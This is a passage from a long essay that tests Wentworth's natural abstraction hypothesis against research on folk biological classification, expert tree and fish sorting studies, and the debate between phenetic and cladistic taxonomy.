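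Roy D'Andrade raised another problem, that people can agree on a classification while looking at different features. Suppose three people compare a gull, a jay and a cardinal, one by their feet, one by their beaks and one by their head crests. These features go together, so all three people decide that the gull is the odd one out. In 1989 Boster and D'Andrade used 16 measurements of size and colour to work out which features each group had relied on. For each set of birds, all the groups relied on the same features, but these features differed between passerines and non-passerines.

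Boster concluded that people share a strategy for finding the most informative features. Because the students and the Jivaroan speakers looked at the same features, we can't use their agreement to test Wentworth's claim that most reasonable choices of features lead to the same clusters. It might have been more useful for evaluating the natural abstraction hypothesis if the two groups had looked at different features.

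### Where agreement stops

The Kalam of the New Guinea highlands (spelled "Karam" in older works) do not class the cassowary as a bird. Its appearance may explain this, since it is large and flightless, with feathers that resemble coarse hair. The anthropologist Ralph Bulmer, who studied the case in 1967, also looked to Kalam beliefs. According to the Portuguese-language bird blog A Passarinhologa, the Kalam spoke of cassowaries in the forest as brothers and cousins, and Bulmer attributed the classification to this mystical relationship. To separate the two explanations, one could ask whether a people who know the cassowary but do not regard it as kin class it as a bird. If they do not, its appearance is probably enough to explain the classification.

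Bats show the same kind of disagreement. The Itza' put them with the birds, according to Atran. The Tzeltal put them with neither birds nor mammals, because bats have wings but are not birds. Anindilyakwa speakers have no word for "bird", and Wilson and Kemp report that they use *wurrajija* for birds, bats and most kinds of insects. The three schemes place bats differently, but none of them splits bats between two groups.

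These cases fit Wentworth's suggestion of a discrete set of categories. The Tzeltal word *chanbalam* is harder to fit. Hunn asked 23 people what it covered, and eight included every animal except humans. Others used it more narrowly. It could cover, for example, only mammals, mammals plus legged reptiles and amphibians, or wider groups that added snakes and then birds. The boundary still moves by whole groups of animals, but it has so many possible positions that calling the set of categories discrete doesn't rule out much.

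Life forms, such as "tree" and "bush", are less stable than generic kinds. Hunn (1976), in *Toward a Perceptual Model of Folk Biological Classification*, notes that many English speakers call willows trees but call some individual willows bushes. The Yurok of northwestern California counted certain plants as bushes because they were "like the lilac", itself a kind of bush. Cecil Brown had proposed that life forms follow universal patterns, but Hunn and Randall found that none of his hypotheses applied very well to Sahaptin, Sinama and Tzeltal, the languages they had studied most carefully. "Tree" is still a common category. Atran finds a division into trees and herbs in ancient Chinese, Greek and Aztec works on plants. Trees do not form a clade, so people can agree on a group that no classification based on ancestry would contain.

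Small creatures often get no name of their own. The Tzeltal word *pehpen* covers most butterflies and moths. Hunn reports that people consistently distinguish six kinds and call the rest "just butterfly" or describe them by colour or size. Uncommon animals that matter little to anyone may get only the name of their life form, much as an English speaker might say "some kind of tree".

Usefulness explains part of this pattern. The Tzeltal distinguish 42 kinds of ants, bees and wasps but only eight kinds of butterflies and moths. Usefulness doesn't explain their 158 categories of birds, most of which, according to Hunn, have no known cultural importance. The Tzeltal may name these birds simply because they are large enough to see clearly and different enough to tell apart.

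### The birds or the eyes

Wilson and Kemp set out to distinguish between two explanations for the match between folk and scientific classifications. In the world-centred explanation, the match comes from the structure of the living world, and in the human-centred one, it comes from the way people perceive that world. The two predict different results where relatedness and appearance conflict, as with quails and buttonquails, which look alike but are not close relatives.

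Wilson and Kemp checked whether each pair of birds in each of the three languages shared a name. They then tried to predict this from an evolutionary tree, from 11 body measurements such as mass and beak length, and from two editions of the same scientific checklist. The 1974 edition was based mainly on visible form and behaviour, while the 2023 edition used modern evidence about ancestry. The table gives each model's score on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards accuracy and penalises complexity. Lower scores are better, and a difference of more than 10 counts as strong evidence.

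| Predictor | Anindilyakwa | Tlingit | Zapotec |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,427 | 986 | 2,853 |
| Evolutionary tree | 3,085 | 686 | 2,060 |
| Body measurements | 2,984 | 609 | 1,938 |
| 2023 checklist | 2,774 | 528 | 1,604 |
| 1974 checklist | 2,678 | 485 | 1,593 |
| 1974 checklist and body measurements | 2,396 | 439 | 1,478 |

The older checklist predicted folk names better than the newer one in all three languages, and adding body measurements improved the predictions further. The little eagle and the whistling kite, for example, share an Anindilyakwa name but belong to different families in the 1974 checklist. The checklist alone gave a 39% chance that they would share a name, and adding body measurements raised it to 66%. Wilson and Kemp conclude that the human-centred explanation fits better. Linnaeus and other Western naturalists used the same senses as everyone else, and the match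 weakened once their successors turned to evidence that people can't see.

That conclusion seems too strong. The measurements are meant to stand in for human perception, but they are made with a ruler and a scale, and a bird's beak is as real as its ancestry. The results show that folk names follow form as well as descent, which leaves open whether a classifier without human eyes would follow form too. The evolutionary tree also predicts names far better than no information, although it comes largely from DNA data that the villagers didn't have. The older checklist's lead is small by comparison, and it may be less certain than the scores suggest, because the models treat each pair of birds as a separate observation even though every bird belongs to many pairs.

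A few cases more directly support the explanation that people sort living things alike because the groups exist in the world. The Iban of Borneo have long distinguished two kinds of marang tree that Western botanists treated as one, and a genetic study published in 2022 supported the Iban. Shared eyesight can't fully explain this match, because the study's evidence came from DNA.

Across all pairs of birds in the same study, the correlation between distance in body measurements and distance on the evolutionary tree was only 0.21 to 0.49, depending on which language's set of birds was used. The measurements leave out colour and much else, but these figures still give little support to Wentworth's view that the choice of features rarely matters, at least when one compares all of a region's birds at once.

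Colour shows that shared perception can produce agreement even where the world has no gaps. Colours vary continuously, but Berlin and Paul Kay found in 1969 that speakers of 20 languages largely agreed on the best examples of their basic colours. A later survey of 111 languages found the same pattern, with complications. The cause of the agreement remains uncertain. Boster recounts that researchers first attributed it to cells in the visual system, then found that the cells' responses didn't match the colours people chose.

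By contrast, Atran finds little in common among ancient Chinese, Greek and Aztec constellations, although many peoples do pick out compact clusters such as the Pleiades. All three peoples had human eyes, so sharing the same eyes does not always lead people to the same groups. Agreement about living things is therefore some evidence of structure in the things themselves, but the example of colour shows why one can't take that for granted.

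### Is folk biology innate?

Scott Atran argues that people are born with a mental system for thinking about living things. It leads them to divide plants and animals into what Atran calls generic species, such as oaks and robins, and to assume that each kind has a hidden essence. People expect a three-legged, purring, albino tiger cub to be a large, striped, roaring animal by nature, even if it never becomes one. According to Atran, urban American and Yukatek Maya children already reason similarly at four or five.

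The main evidence comes from an experiment with 12 Itza' and 21 people raised in Michigan. Participants heard that every member of one category had a property, such as susceptibility to an invented disease, and judged whether all, few or no members of a wider category would have it too. Atran reports that both groups readily extended a property from a kind of oak to oaks in general but were much less willing to extend it from oaks to trees.

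The Michigan result is surprising because Eleanor Rosch had found that American students most readily recognise and name plants at the level of "tree". On one nature walk, students used only that word for 75% of the species they saw. If their reasoning followed what they could easily see, they should have preferred "tree" to "oak". Atran also argues that the world alone can't explain the result, because the gaps between species are about as wide in Michigan as in Guatemala, while the two peoples differ greatly in how well they see those gaps. He concludes that they must share an expectation about where biological properties belong.

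One less demanding explanation is that the Michigan participants could have known from books that "tree" covers very different plants, even if they could not tell a beech from an elm. Atran replies that people can learn from language that "beech" names a kind, but not the expectation that members of a kind share hidden properties. But Americans know dogs and cats well, and could have learned that expectation from them before extending it to beeches.

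In Hunn's account, when many features vary together, people stop checking them one by one and perceive a single overall pattern, such as "raccoonness". This requires no special mental system for biology, because it could happen with any objects that have enough correlated features and clear enough gaps between them. Living things have both because of how they evolved. By contrast, Boster notes that soils vary smoothly in colour and texture, and people name few of the possible combinations.

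Berlin's *Ethnobiological Classification* (1992) attributes the regularities to a largely unconscious appreciation of natural affinities, an explanation compatible with either account. Even an innate system would be some evidence about the world, since natural selection would favour habits of classification that worked. Atran thinks that the need to find food and avoid danger shaped these habits, and that relationships reaching back millions of years mattered little to our ancestors. This fits the field evidence fairly well, since people are good at recognising local species and less reliable about larger groups.

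The number of peoples who agree can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If ten peoples had the same category and each independently tripled the odds that it was natural, the odds would rise 59,049-fold. But all ten share one kind of brain, despite their differences in language, diet and belief. If human perception would lead them all to the same category whether or not it was natural, the other nine add almost nothing to the evidence from the first.

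One possible way around this problem is to have a learner with different senses sort Boster's bird specimens. If the pattern comes from the birds themselves, that learner should also agree with ornithologists more closely about hawks and toucans than about flycatchers and tanagers. There is no reason to expect that difference if the pattern comes from human eyes.

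## Do people with different purposes sort living things differently?

The wood tick senses mammals differently from the way people do. It responds to butyric acid, which mammals give off, and so picks out almost the same animals as the human category "mammal". Medin, Ross and colleagues, in *Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish*, use the tick to show that two classifiers can reach the same category in different ways. Classifiers can also differ in purpose, as a tick needs only a meal while people want many things from plants and animals. Anthropologists have long argued over whether folk classification serves those wants. *Cognition, culture and utility* traces the argument to Bronisław Malinowski, who thought indigenous knowledge of nature helped people survive, and Claude Lévi-Strauss, who thought it satisfied the intellect.

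Researchers can study this question by comparing people who know the same organisms well but use them differently. These people might sort the organisms into different groups. They might instead make the same groups but draw different conclusions from them, or have all the same categories and differ only in which they think of first. In the last case, purpose affects how people use their categories but not which categories they have.

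### Trees and the people who work with them

In 1997 Douglas Medin, Elizabeth Lynch, John Coley and Scott Atran asked three kinds of tree expert (taxonomists, landscapers and maintenance workers) to sort cards with tree names on them. According to *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996), taxonomists do research, consulting and teaching; landscapers choose attractive, low-maintenance trees to suit particular places; and maintenance workers plant, prune, treat and remove trees in parks and along streets.

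The taxonomists and maintenance workers grouped trees in ways that matched the scientific classification fairly well, while the landscapers tended to group them by use. The correlation with the scientific classification ranged from 0.37 to 0.85, depending on the type of expert. Evidently, long experience with trees doesn't lead everyone to group them as botanists do.

Experience can even lead people away from the scientific classification. In 1989 Boster and Jeffrey Johnson found that commercial fishermen's groupings of ocean fish matched it less closely than novices' did. The title of their paper, "Form or function", suggests that this is because novices can go only by what a fish looks like, while fishermen also know what it is good for. Among birdwatchers, by contrast, experts agree with the scientific classification more than novices do. Medin and colleagues suggest that expertise brings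 people closer to the scientific classification when their goals follow it, as birdwatchers' do, and takes them further away when their goals call for different groupings.

People who agree on a category may still disagree about its best examples. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate 48 trees by how good an example of a tree each was. The experts preferred tall trees that were not weedy, and their ratings varied with the kind of work they did. The best examples were not the trees that most resembled other trees in either group.

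### Inferences that don't follow the groups

The maintenance workers sorted trees much as science does, but they did not reason about them as the taxonomists did. Coley and colleagues told experts about two new diseases, one affecting the eastern white pine and the weeping willow, and the other affecting the white birch and the river birch. They asked which disease would affect more other kinds of tree. Pines and willows are less alike than two birches, so a disease that attacks both might seem able to attack almost any tree. Over a series of such questions, taxonomists chose the more varied pair 86% of the time and landscapers 71%, but maintenance workers only 27%.

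Almost all the maintenance workers chose the birches, often because birches catch diseases easily and cities plant so many of them. That is a sensible answer to a question about disease. The Itza' Maya answered similarly, choosing the more varied pair of mammals only 35% of the time, compared with 96% for Michigan students. Comparing only the Itza' with the students would have made the gap look like a difference between cultures. Formal education doesn't explain the gap either, since experts with and without college degrees gave similar answers.

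The landscapers had grouped trees by use, but those groups did not predict their inferences on a separate reasoning task. The maintenance workers' groups predicted the landscapers' inferences best. The landscapers could evidently reason with a classification they had not produced when asked to sort, so a single sort may not reveal all the categories a person has.

The property that people are asked about also makes a difference. Proffitt, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Expertise and category-based induction*, gave all three types of tree expert the disease question. *Knowledge and Category-Based Induction*, by Coley, Shafto and colleagues, reports that 56% of the experts' explanations mentioned causes or ecology. Being asked about a disease may simply have made the experts think about how diseases spread.

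Patrick Shafto and Coley tested this in 2003 with commercial fishermen and undergraduates. They showed each person pairs of sea creatures that shared either "a property called theta" or "a disease called theta", and asked which other local creatures would have it too. The students expected both the property and the disease in similar creatures. The fishermen did the same with the property, but they were more likely than average to expect the disease in animals that ate the affected creatures, though not in animals that those creatures ate. They apparently reasoned that a predator can catch a disease from its prey. Similarity still had some influence on their answers about the disease, but less than on their answers about the property.

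The fishermen had at least two ways of relating the same fish to each other, and used whichever suited the question. An observer who asked only about disease might have concluded that they did not classify fish by similarity.

### Two groups of fishermen in Wisconsin

Medin and colleagues compared 16 fishing experts from the Menominee, a Native American people in Wisconsin, with 16 European Americans from around Shawano, the nearest town. The Menominee had fished for an average of 44 years and the Shawano group for 37.5. Both groups used the same methods to catch mostly the same species, and nobody had formally studied fish. The Shawano fishermen cared more about sport and the Menominee more about food, but the groups differed more in culture than in practical purpose.

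Each person sorted 44 kinds of fish into categories that "go together by nature" and explained each category. A single shared pattern accounted for 57% of the variation among the 32 people, and the average sorts of the two groups matched the scientific classification about equally well, with correlations of 0.60 for the Menominee and 0.62 for the Shawano group. But the two groups gave very different reasons for their categories.

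| Reason for a group | Menominee | Shawano |
|---|---|---|
| Kind or form, such as "bass family" | 33% | 62% |
| Ecology, such as "river fish" | 40% | 6% |
| Use or value, such as "game fish" | 27% | 32% |

Some of the groups differed too. The Menominee tended to put trout near suckers and other river fish, while the Shawano fishermen put trout near other desirable fish. Unlike the Menominee, the Shawano fishermen also dismissed suckers as "garbage fish".

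In a second experiment, 15 people from each group considered 21 species, two at a time, and said whether either affected the other. They answered a question every six to ten seconds. The Menominee reported a relation in 62% of possible cases and the Shawano group in 46%. The two groups reported similar numbers of simple food-chain relations, but the Menominee reported more in which fish helped each other or affected each other in both directions. For example, 60% of the Menominee reported a mutual relation between the northern pike and the walleye, compared with 7% of the Shawano group. Pike eat walleyes, but a large walleye may also eat a small pike. The Shawano fishermen seemed to be picturing adult fish, the ones they hope to catch.

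### Changing the question and the pace

The Shawano fishermen had hardly ever mentioned habitat when they sorted freely, but they knew where the fish lived as well as the Menominee did. To test whether the Menominee knew more ecology, Medin and colleagues asked 14 people from each group to put together the fish that share a habitat, and the difference between the groups disappeared. One shared pattern accounted for 72% of the variation, and people agreed with members of the other group about as well as with members of their own.

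About a year after the rapid questions, the researchers asked about 34 of the same pairs during a longer interview, at a relaxed pace of around 30 seconds per pair.

| Average number of relations reported for the 34 pairs | Menominee | Shawano |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid questions | 28.3 | 17.3 |
| Relaxed questions | 32.6 | 29.3 |

The gap fell from 11 relations to 3.3 and was no longer statistically reliable. Given more time, the Shawano fishermen mentioned many more mutual relations and more cases of one fish eating another's eggs. Medin and colleagues conclude that the groups have the same knowledge but different "habits of mind".

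The evidence from the slower questions is suggestive at best. The researchers had used them only as a filler task, the list was much shorter than before, and some people had already answered the rapid version. With only 14 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest difference. The habitat sort is better evidence because it showed strong agreement, while the slower questions only failed to show a difference.

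*Development of Conceptual Flexibility in Intuitive Biology* (Betz and Coley, 2020) describes an experiment in which students at an urban university made fewer ecological inferences about animals when they had to hurry, but just as many based on kind. The Menominee reported almost as many ecological relations in a hurry as at leisure, which makes it doubtful that people in general sort by kind first and consider ecology only when they have time. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but what comes to mind first seems to depend at least partly on habit.

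Some disagreements would remain even with more time. In the Guatemalan rainforest, the Itza' and two groups of more recent settlers classify plants and animals similarly but disagree about how they affect one another. Medin and colleagues suspect that these disagreements are real differences in belief. When a hummingbird visits a banana flower, one person may see it pollinating the plant while another sees it knocking off the petals.

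### Having a category or working it out

Betz and Coley call a relation "salient" if it comes to mind easily, and "available" if a person either has it in memory or can readily work it out from what is there. An experimenter who asks for fish that share a habitat supplies the rule, so a fisherman who knows where each fish lives can follow it without ever having grouped fish that way before. Strictly, the habitat sort shows only that the Shawano fishermen could work out the category, which is all that Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees.

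A stricter test is to have people sort the same things again in a new way, without suggesting how. Betz and Coley did this with 348 Massachusetts schoolchildren and nine cards. The cards showed a bird, an invertebrate and a plant from each of three habitats (forest, meadow and wetland), so a child could put the duck with the blue jay or with the cattails. In the first sort, 76% of the pairs that children put together were of the same kind and 11% shared a habitat. In the second, the figures were 33% and 31%.

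Betz and Coley take this as evidence that many children could draw on ecological relations. But nine cards make 36 possible pairs, of which nine share a kind and nine share a habitat, so random grouping would produce about 25% of each. The second sort was not much better than that. The children's explanations are stronger evidence, because the share mentioning ecology rose from 19% to 55%. Some of these were about what animals eat, which need not pair things from the same habitat. Many children clearly had ideas about ecology, but they may not have had a category such as "wetland species".

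Among children who could sort both ways, those who used more ecological groups in their first sort were slightly more likely to extend a new property or disease from an organism to its ecological partner, such as from an oak to a squirrel rather than to grass. Their second sorts did not predict these inferences. Two learners could therefore have the same categories and still regularly make different predictions, because each uses a different category first.

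In the fishing study, nobody asked the Menominee to set habitat aside and sort only by kind. They probably could have, since a third of the reasons they gave already referred to kind or form, but the direct evidence that people can switch comes from the Shawano fishermen.

### Names and field guides

A sceptic could reply that the Wisconsin and Chicago experts all grew up learning the same categories from English names and field guides. The reply has some merit, because the experimenters used cards with names on them, and a reader can tell from names like "white birch" and "river birch" which trees belong together. The Shawano fishermen also grouped the American eel with the lamprey eel, although the American eel is more closely related to a cow than to a lamprey. The shared name may have misled them, or they may have noticed that both animals are long and thin, which is probably why the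 animals share a name.

Books can't account for all of the results. Scientists place carp in the minnow family and darters in the perch family, but the experts in both groups rarely did, apparently because carp are much larger than most minnows and darters much smaller than most perch. Fishing would also correct mistaken beliefs about habitats, since people who look for walleye in the wrong water catch none. The Itza' did not learn about plants from American field guides, yet some of them argued that a disease spreads more easily from a tall plant to a short one than the other way round. A few Chicago maintenance workers argued the same, though this is agreement about causes rather than about how to group plants.

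The Shawano category of "garbage fish" raises a different problem for Wentworth, who holds that a learner's needs affect which natural abstractions it uses but don't create new ones. Studying the fish alone would not reveal which ones anglers despise. An outsider could still learn the category by studying the fish and the anglers together, much as the Menominee presumably know what their neighbours think of suckers. This answer preserves Wentworth's claim, but it adds a natural abstraction for every purpose that anyone has, which makes it harder to maintain that there are few of them.

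We also can't tell from these two studies whether people who sort "by kind" are following form or ancestry. Medin and colleagues counted family membership and body shape as a single type of reason, and the birds on Betz and Coley's cards were related and also looked alike.

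## Do similarity and ancestry each yield a single classification?

People who sort animals "by kind" seldom have to choose between form and ancestry, because relatives usually look alike. Naturalists were in the same position for centuries. In 1859, Charles Darwin called common descent "the hidden bond which naturalists have been unconsciously seeking". A century later, a dispute began between pheneticists, who wanted to classify organisms by overall similarity, whatever its cause, and cladists, who wanted to classify them by ancestry alone.

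Both schools hoped to replace the taxonomist's judgement with a method that would give everyone the same classification. If such a method produced the same groups from independent sets of traits, that would be good evidence that the groups reflect the organisms and not the taxonomist's choices.

### Measuring overall similarity

In 1963, Robert Sokal and Peter Sneath published the founding textbook of phenetics, which they called numerical taxonomy, and in 1973 they published a successor. Sneath's *This Week's Citation Classic* describes a method that uses many equally weighted traits and a clustering algorithm to produce "objective groupings". A taxonomist scores every organism on as many traits as possible, and a computer finds the distance between each pair, for example by counting the traits on which they differ. The computer joins the closest pair into a group, recalculates that group's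 distance to everything else, and repeats until all the organisms belong to one tree. Sneath worked on bacteria, whose history was then almost unknown, and saw no logical reason to give one trait more weight than another.

Six traits of four animals are enough to show how the method works and where it runs into trouble.

| Trait | Dolphin | Cow | Tuna | Shark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin on the back | yes | no | yes | yes |
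| Torpedo-shaped body | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Broad swimming tail | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Milk | yes | yes | no | no |
| Four-chambered heart | yes | yes | no | no |
| Three small bones in the middle ear | yes | yes | no | no |

The tuna and the shark match on every trait, so the computer joins them first. The dolphin differs from them on three traits and from the cow on three, so it is equally close to both. If the taxonomist adds lungs as a seventh trait, the dolphin joins the cow, but if the taxonomist adds paddle-shaped front limbs instead, it joins the fish.

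Pheneticists hoped to avoid this problem by using a hundred traits or more. That helps only if the traits are a fair sample, and there is no complete list of traits to sample from. One anatomist might count the three ear bones as a single trait, while another counts each bone separately and so gives the ear three times the weight.

### The ugly duckling

Counting every possible trait doesn't help either. Four animals can form 16 different sets, if we include the empty set and the set of all four. The dolphin and the cow occur together in four of them: the pair alone, the pair with the tuna, the pair with the shark, and all four animals. Every other pair also occurs together in four sets. In general, *n* things form 2ⁿ sets, and any two of them occur together in 2ⁿ⁻² of those sets. If every set counts as a property its members share, all pairs are equally alike. Watanabe called this the theorem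 of the ugly duckling, because it makes a duckling and a swan as similar as two swans. In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe treats it as one case of a more general theorem about how judgements of similarity depend on logic and language.

One could reply that most of these sets don't correspond to real properties, since nobody has a use for the set that contains only the cow and the shark. That reply requires a way to tell which properties are artificial, which is surprisingly hard to find. Suppose one biologist scores animals on whether they have a fin on the back and whether they give milk. The dolphin has both traits, the tuna has only the fin, and the cow has only the milk, so the cow differs from the dolphin on one trait and from the tuna on two.

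A second biologist also scores the fin, but replaces milk with a trait called "matched", which an animal has if it has both a fin and milk, or neither. The dolphin now has both traits, the tuna has only the fin, and the cow has neither. The cow differs from the tuna on one trait and from the dolphin on two, so the order has reversed. The two biologists have recorded the same facts, and each could work out the other's scores. Which trait looks contrived depends on which one a biologist starts with, because milk can be defined from "matched" in the same way, as the trait an animal has if it is both finned and matched, or neither.

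*Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (Blumson 2022) reviews responses to this problem. James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny, who write about biodiversity, concluded that building a classification on overall similarity is "hopeless". Blumson thinks similarity depends on shared properties, weighted by how natural or important they are. This preserves the ordinary idea that two ducklings are more alike than a duckling and a swan. But it also means that we can't use similarity to discover which categories are natural, because we would need to know which properties are natural before we could measure similarity. Equal weighting doesn't avoid the problem, because a pheneticist who gives every trait on a list the same weight still gives zero weight to every trait left off it.

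A learner has a practical reason to prefer "milk" to "matched". An animal that gives milk probably also has hair and three bones in its middle ear, but knowing that an animal is matched does little to help predict its other traits. In *Natural classification*, the introduction to a book written with Malte Ebach, Wilkins (2014) makes this predictive power the test of a good classification. Wilkins extends the biologists' word "homologies" to features that support predictions about unobserved cases in any science, and uses "analogies" for features that provide no information beyond what was used to choose them. On this view, the way traits occur together in the world can determine their weights. If so, different sets of well-chosen traits should lead to the same groups.

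### Larvae and adults

Rohlf (1963), in *Congruence of Larval and Adult Classifications in Aedes*, compared classifications of one group of mosquitoes based on larvae and on adults, and found that they agreed only in part. Sokal and Sneath had expected any large set of traits to reflect an organism's genes as a whole, and therefore to give much the same classification as any other large set. Insects that undergo metamorphosis allow a good test of this expectation because each species has two very different bodies, such as a mosquito's aquatic larva and flying adult. Pheneticists later gave up the strong form of the expectation.

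A much larger analysis in 2004 compared 119 species from the mosquito tribe that includes *Aedes*, using 172 traits of eggs, larvae, pupae and adults. It did not reproduce the accepted genera, which earlier taxonomists had based mainly on adult anatomy. When every trait had equal weight, eight other genera fell inside a mixture of *Aedes* and one close relative. Under a different weighting, seven did, so the choice of weights mattered even among specialists who had agreed on the traits.

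In 1978, Mary Mickevich used such comparisons to test the two schools against each other. For several groups of animals, she built one classification from each of two or more sets of traits, and found that cladistic classifications matched each other better than phenetic ones did. Rohlf and Sokal disputed this, and Mickevich replied that they had misunderstood. The question was hard to settle partly because there are many ways to measure how well two classifications agree. Rohlf, Colless and Hart were still re-examining it in *Taxonomic Congruence* (1983), so it would be unwise to rely much on the original result.

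James Farris, a leading cladist, argued that the tree requiring the fewest changes in traits allows the shortest description of those traits, and that a phylogenetic classification therefore carries more information about them than a phenetic one. For example, marking the branch from which all mammals descend records that they give milk, without writing "yes" beside each of several thousand species.

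This is close to true by definition for the traits used to build the tree, since Farris chooses the tree that requires the fewest changes and then judges it by the number of changes. The claim is more interesting for traits that nobody has examined yet. Cladists have a causal argument for it in that case, because descendants inherit many features from an ancestor besides the ones a taxonomist scored.

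### How to find a clade

The German entomologist Willi Hennig set out the principles of cladistics in 1950. His main point was that only some similarities are evidence of close relationship. A frog, a lizard and a cow all have four limbs, but this doesn't show which two are most closely related, because all three inherited the limbs from a common ancestor. The lizard and the cow also develop inside watertight membranes that the frog lacks. These membranes evolved after the frog's lineage branched off, so they are evidence that the lizard and the cow belong to a clade that excludes the frog. Cladists call such a feature a shared derived trait.

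Velasco (2012), in *The Future of Systematics*, explains why the pattern of such traits suggests a tree rather than a ladder. Only mammals have hair and only birds have feathers, so a ladder would need to put both at the top. Every group with the watertight egg also has four limbs or had ancestors with them, while no animal has both hair and a gizzard like a bird's. Groups either sit inside one another or don't overlap, as expected if lineages branch and pass on their traits.

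A cladist can tell which traits are derived by looking at a more distant relative. In the table of six traits, the shark can serve as that relative for the dolphin, the cow and the tuna. The shark has the fin, the torpedo shape and the swimming tail, so sharing them is no evidence that the dolphin and the tuna are close relatives. It lacks milk, the four-chambered heart and the ear bones, so these traits do count as evidence for joining the dolphin with the cow. The same data then no longer produce a tie. A tree that joins the dolphin with the cow requires six changes, one for each trait. The two alternatives each require nine, because the mammalian traits would have to change twice.

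The method gets the right tree here but wrongly treats the fin on the dolphin's back as inherited from a fish, when dolphins evolved theirs separately. Adding a lizard and a hippopotamus to the table would correct this, because the tree would then require fewer changes if land vertebrates lost the fin and dolphins later evolved a new one. Traits often conflict in this way, so cladists choose the tree with the fewest changes overall. Since that rule always produces an answer, we still need to know whether independent sets of traits produce the same one.

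### Five proteins

David Penny, Leslie Foulds and Michael Hendy tested this in 1982. The philosopher Karl Popper had called Darwinism "a metaphysical research program" and not a testable theory, and Penny wanted to find a prediction that could fail. If species descend from common ancestors, different proteins from the same species should give the same family tree. The three researchers built trees for 11 species from each of five proteins.

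The number of possible trees makes this a demanding test. Three species can be joined in only one way, if we ignore where the oldest point of the tree lies. That tree has three branches, and a fourth species could attach to any of them. Attaching it creates two more branches, so there are five places for the next species, then seven, and so on up to 17 for the eleventh. The number of possible trees is therefore

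3 × 5 × 7 × 9 × 11 × 13 × 15 × 17 = 34,459,425.

The computers available to them could not check so many trees. Hendy and Penny developed a way to skip every tree built from an incomplete one that already required more changes than the best complete tree found so far.

They compared trees using a measure that Foulds had published with David Robinson. Cutting an internal branch divides the species into two sets, and a full tree of 11 species has eight such branches. The distance between two trees is the number of divisions that appear in only one of them, so it runs from 0 to 16. Rodrigo (2009) explains that the team compared the distances between their protein trees with the distances between random trees. The protein trees differed from one another, but they were far more alike than expected by chance.

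In natural latent terms, each protein is a separate observation and the family tree is the latent that explains what they share. The tree comes close to satisfying redundancy, because we can recover much of it from any one protein. It plausibly also comes close to satisfying mediation, since once we know how the species are related, a mutation in one protein is usually little help in predicting a mutation in another. Two cladists who each had only one protein, and not the same one, would end up with similar groups.

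Rodrigo admires the experiment but doubts that it tested evolution. If the five trees had been no more alike than random ones, biologists would have looked for an evolutionary explanation, such as the exchange of genes between species, rather than give up the theory. In 1989, Penny and two colleagues used the same methods to rule out a clearer alternative, the astronomers Fred Hoyle and Chandra Wickramasinghe's proposal that influenza viruses arrive from space. If new viruses kept arriving on comets, there would be no reason to expect the strains in successive epidemics to be close relatives. Penny and colleagues showed that the strains were closely related.

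### Genes, bodies and maps

Emile Zuckerkandl and Linus Pauling had proposed a broader comparison in 1965, between trees built from molecules and trees built from anatomy. They wrote that a match would be the best single proof that large-scale evolution had happened. In *Pattern pluralism and the Tree of Life hypothesis*, Doolittle and Bapteste (2007) object that the two kinds of evidence are not independent, because genes help to build bodies. The objection is fair, but it applies less to DNA that has little or no effect on the body.

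Biologists usually trust the molecular tree where it conflicts with the anatomical one. Molecular data split up some groups that anatomists had long accepted, and placed golden moles with elephants and aardvarks instead of with the true moles they resemble. Preferring the molecular tree just because it is molecular would beg the question, so biologists need evidence that was not used to build either tree.

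In 2022, Oyston and colleagues used geography to compare 48 pairs of trees, each with one molecular and one morphological tree for the same group of animals or plants. New species usually arise near their ancestors, so close relatives on a correct tree should tend to live in the same places. Using records of which regions each species lived in, the researchers counted how many times lineages must have entered or left a region if each tree was correct. They then shuffled the species' ranges 10,000 times and counted again. A score of 1 means the tree fits the species' ranges perfectly, and a score of 0 means it fits no better than the average shuffle.

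| Evidence | Groups compared | Mean score, morphological trees | Mean score, molecular trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 48 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Order of first fossils (a separate index) | 23 | 0.774 | 0.780 |

The molecular trees fitted geography better on average, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). Morphological trees did slightly better for some groups, including bats, squirrels and pines. But both kinds of tree scored much closer to 0 than to 1, since animals move and seeds drift. The order in which groups appear in the fossil record did not distinguish between the two kinds of tree, perhaps because fewer than half the groups had enough fossils.

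Most of the 48 groups were land or freshwater vertebrates, so the result may not hold for marine life. It still helps to explain why classifications based on form and on ancestry differ. A morphologist and a geneticist who both want to reconstruct history are looking for the same tree, and geographic evidence can show which of them is closer to it. A pheneticist who wants to record overall similarity has no such check, because weighting the traits differently would give a different classification without being a mistake.

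### When genes disagree

Different genes can also have different family trees, even when each tree is correct. Suppose species A and B separated soon after their common ancestor separated from species C. If we trace one copy of a gene from A and one from B back in time, both reach the same ancestral population. If that population has *N* breeding individuals, each carrying two copies of the gene, the chance that the two lines meet in any one generation is 1 in 2*N*, and the chance that they still haven't met after *t* generations is about e^(−*t*/2*N*).

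If they haven't met by then, both lines reach the older population that also contains the line from C. Any two of the three lines are now equally likely to meet first, and two of the three possibilities give a tree that conflicts with the history of the species. The chance of a conflict is therefore

(2/3) × e^(−*t*/2*N*).

With 10,000 breeding individuals and 20,000 generations between the two separations, about a quarter of genes would give the wrong tree. With 100,000 generations, fewer than one in 200 would. Biologists call this incomplete lineage sorting. For example, chimpanzees are our closest living relatives, but geneticists who sequenced the gorilla genome found that in roughly 30% of it, the gorilla is closer to humans or to chimpanzees than those two are to each other.

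This weakens the claim that one can recover the tree from any single gene, but it does not make the tree arbitrary. For three species, the calculation predicts that the right tree will be the most common and the two wrong trees equally common. A large random sample of genes should therefore reveal the right tree, much as Wentworth and Lorell's large sets of dogs reveal what dogs are like.

Hybrids pose a harder problem, because they join branches that had already separated. Velasco cites an estimate that at least 25% of plant species and 10% of animal species form hybrids with other species in nature. If hybrids breed with one of the parent species, genes pass from one branch of the tree to another. Biologists also dispute what a species is, and the answer determines how much of this can happen before two branches count as one.

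### Can an algorithm find a tree that isn't there?

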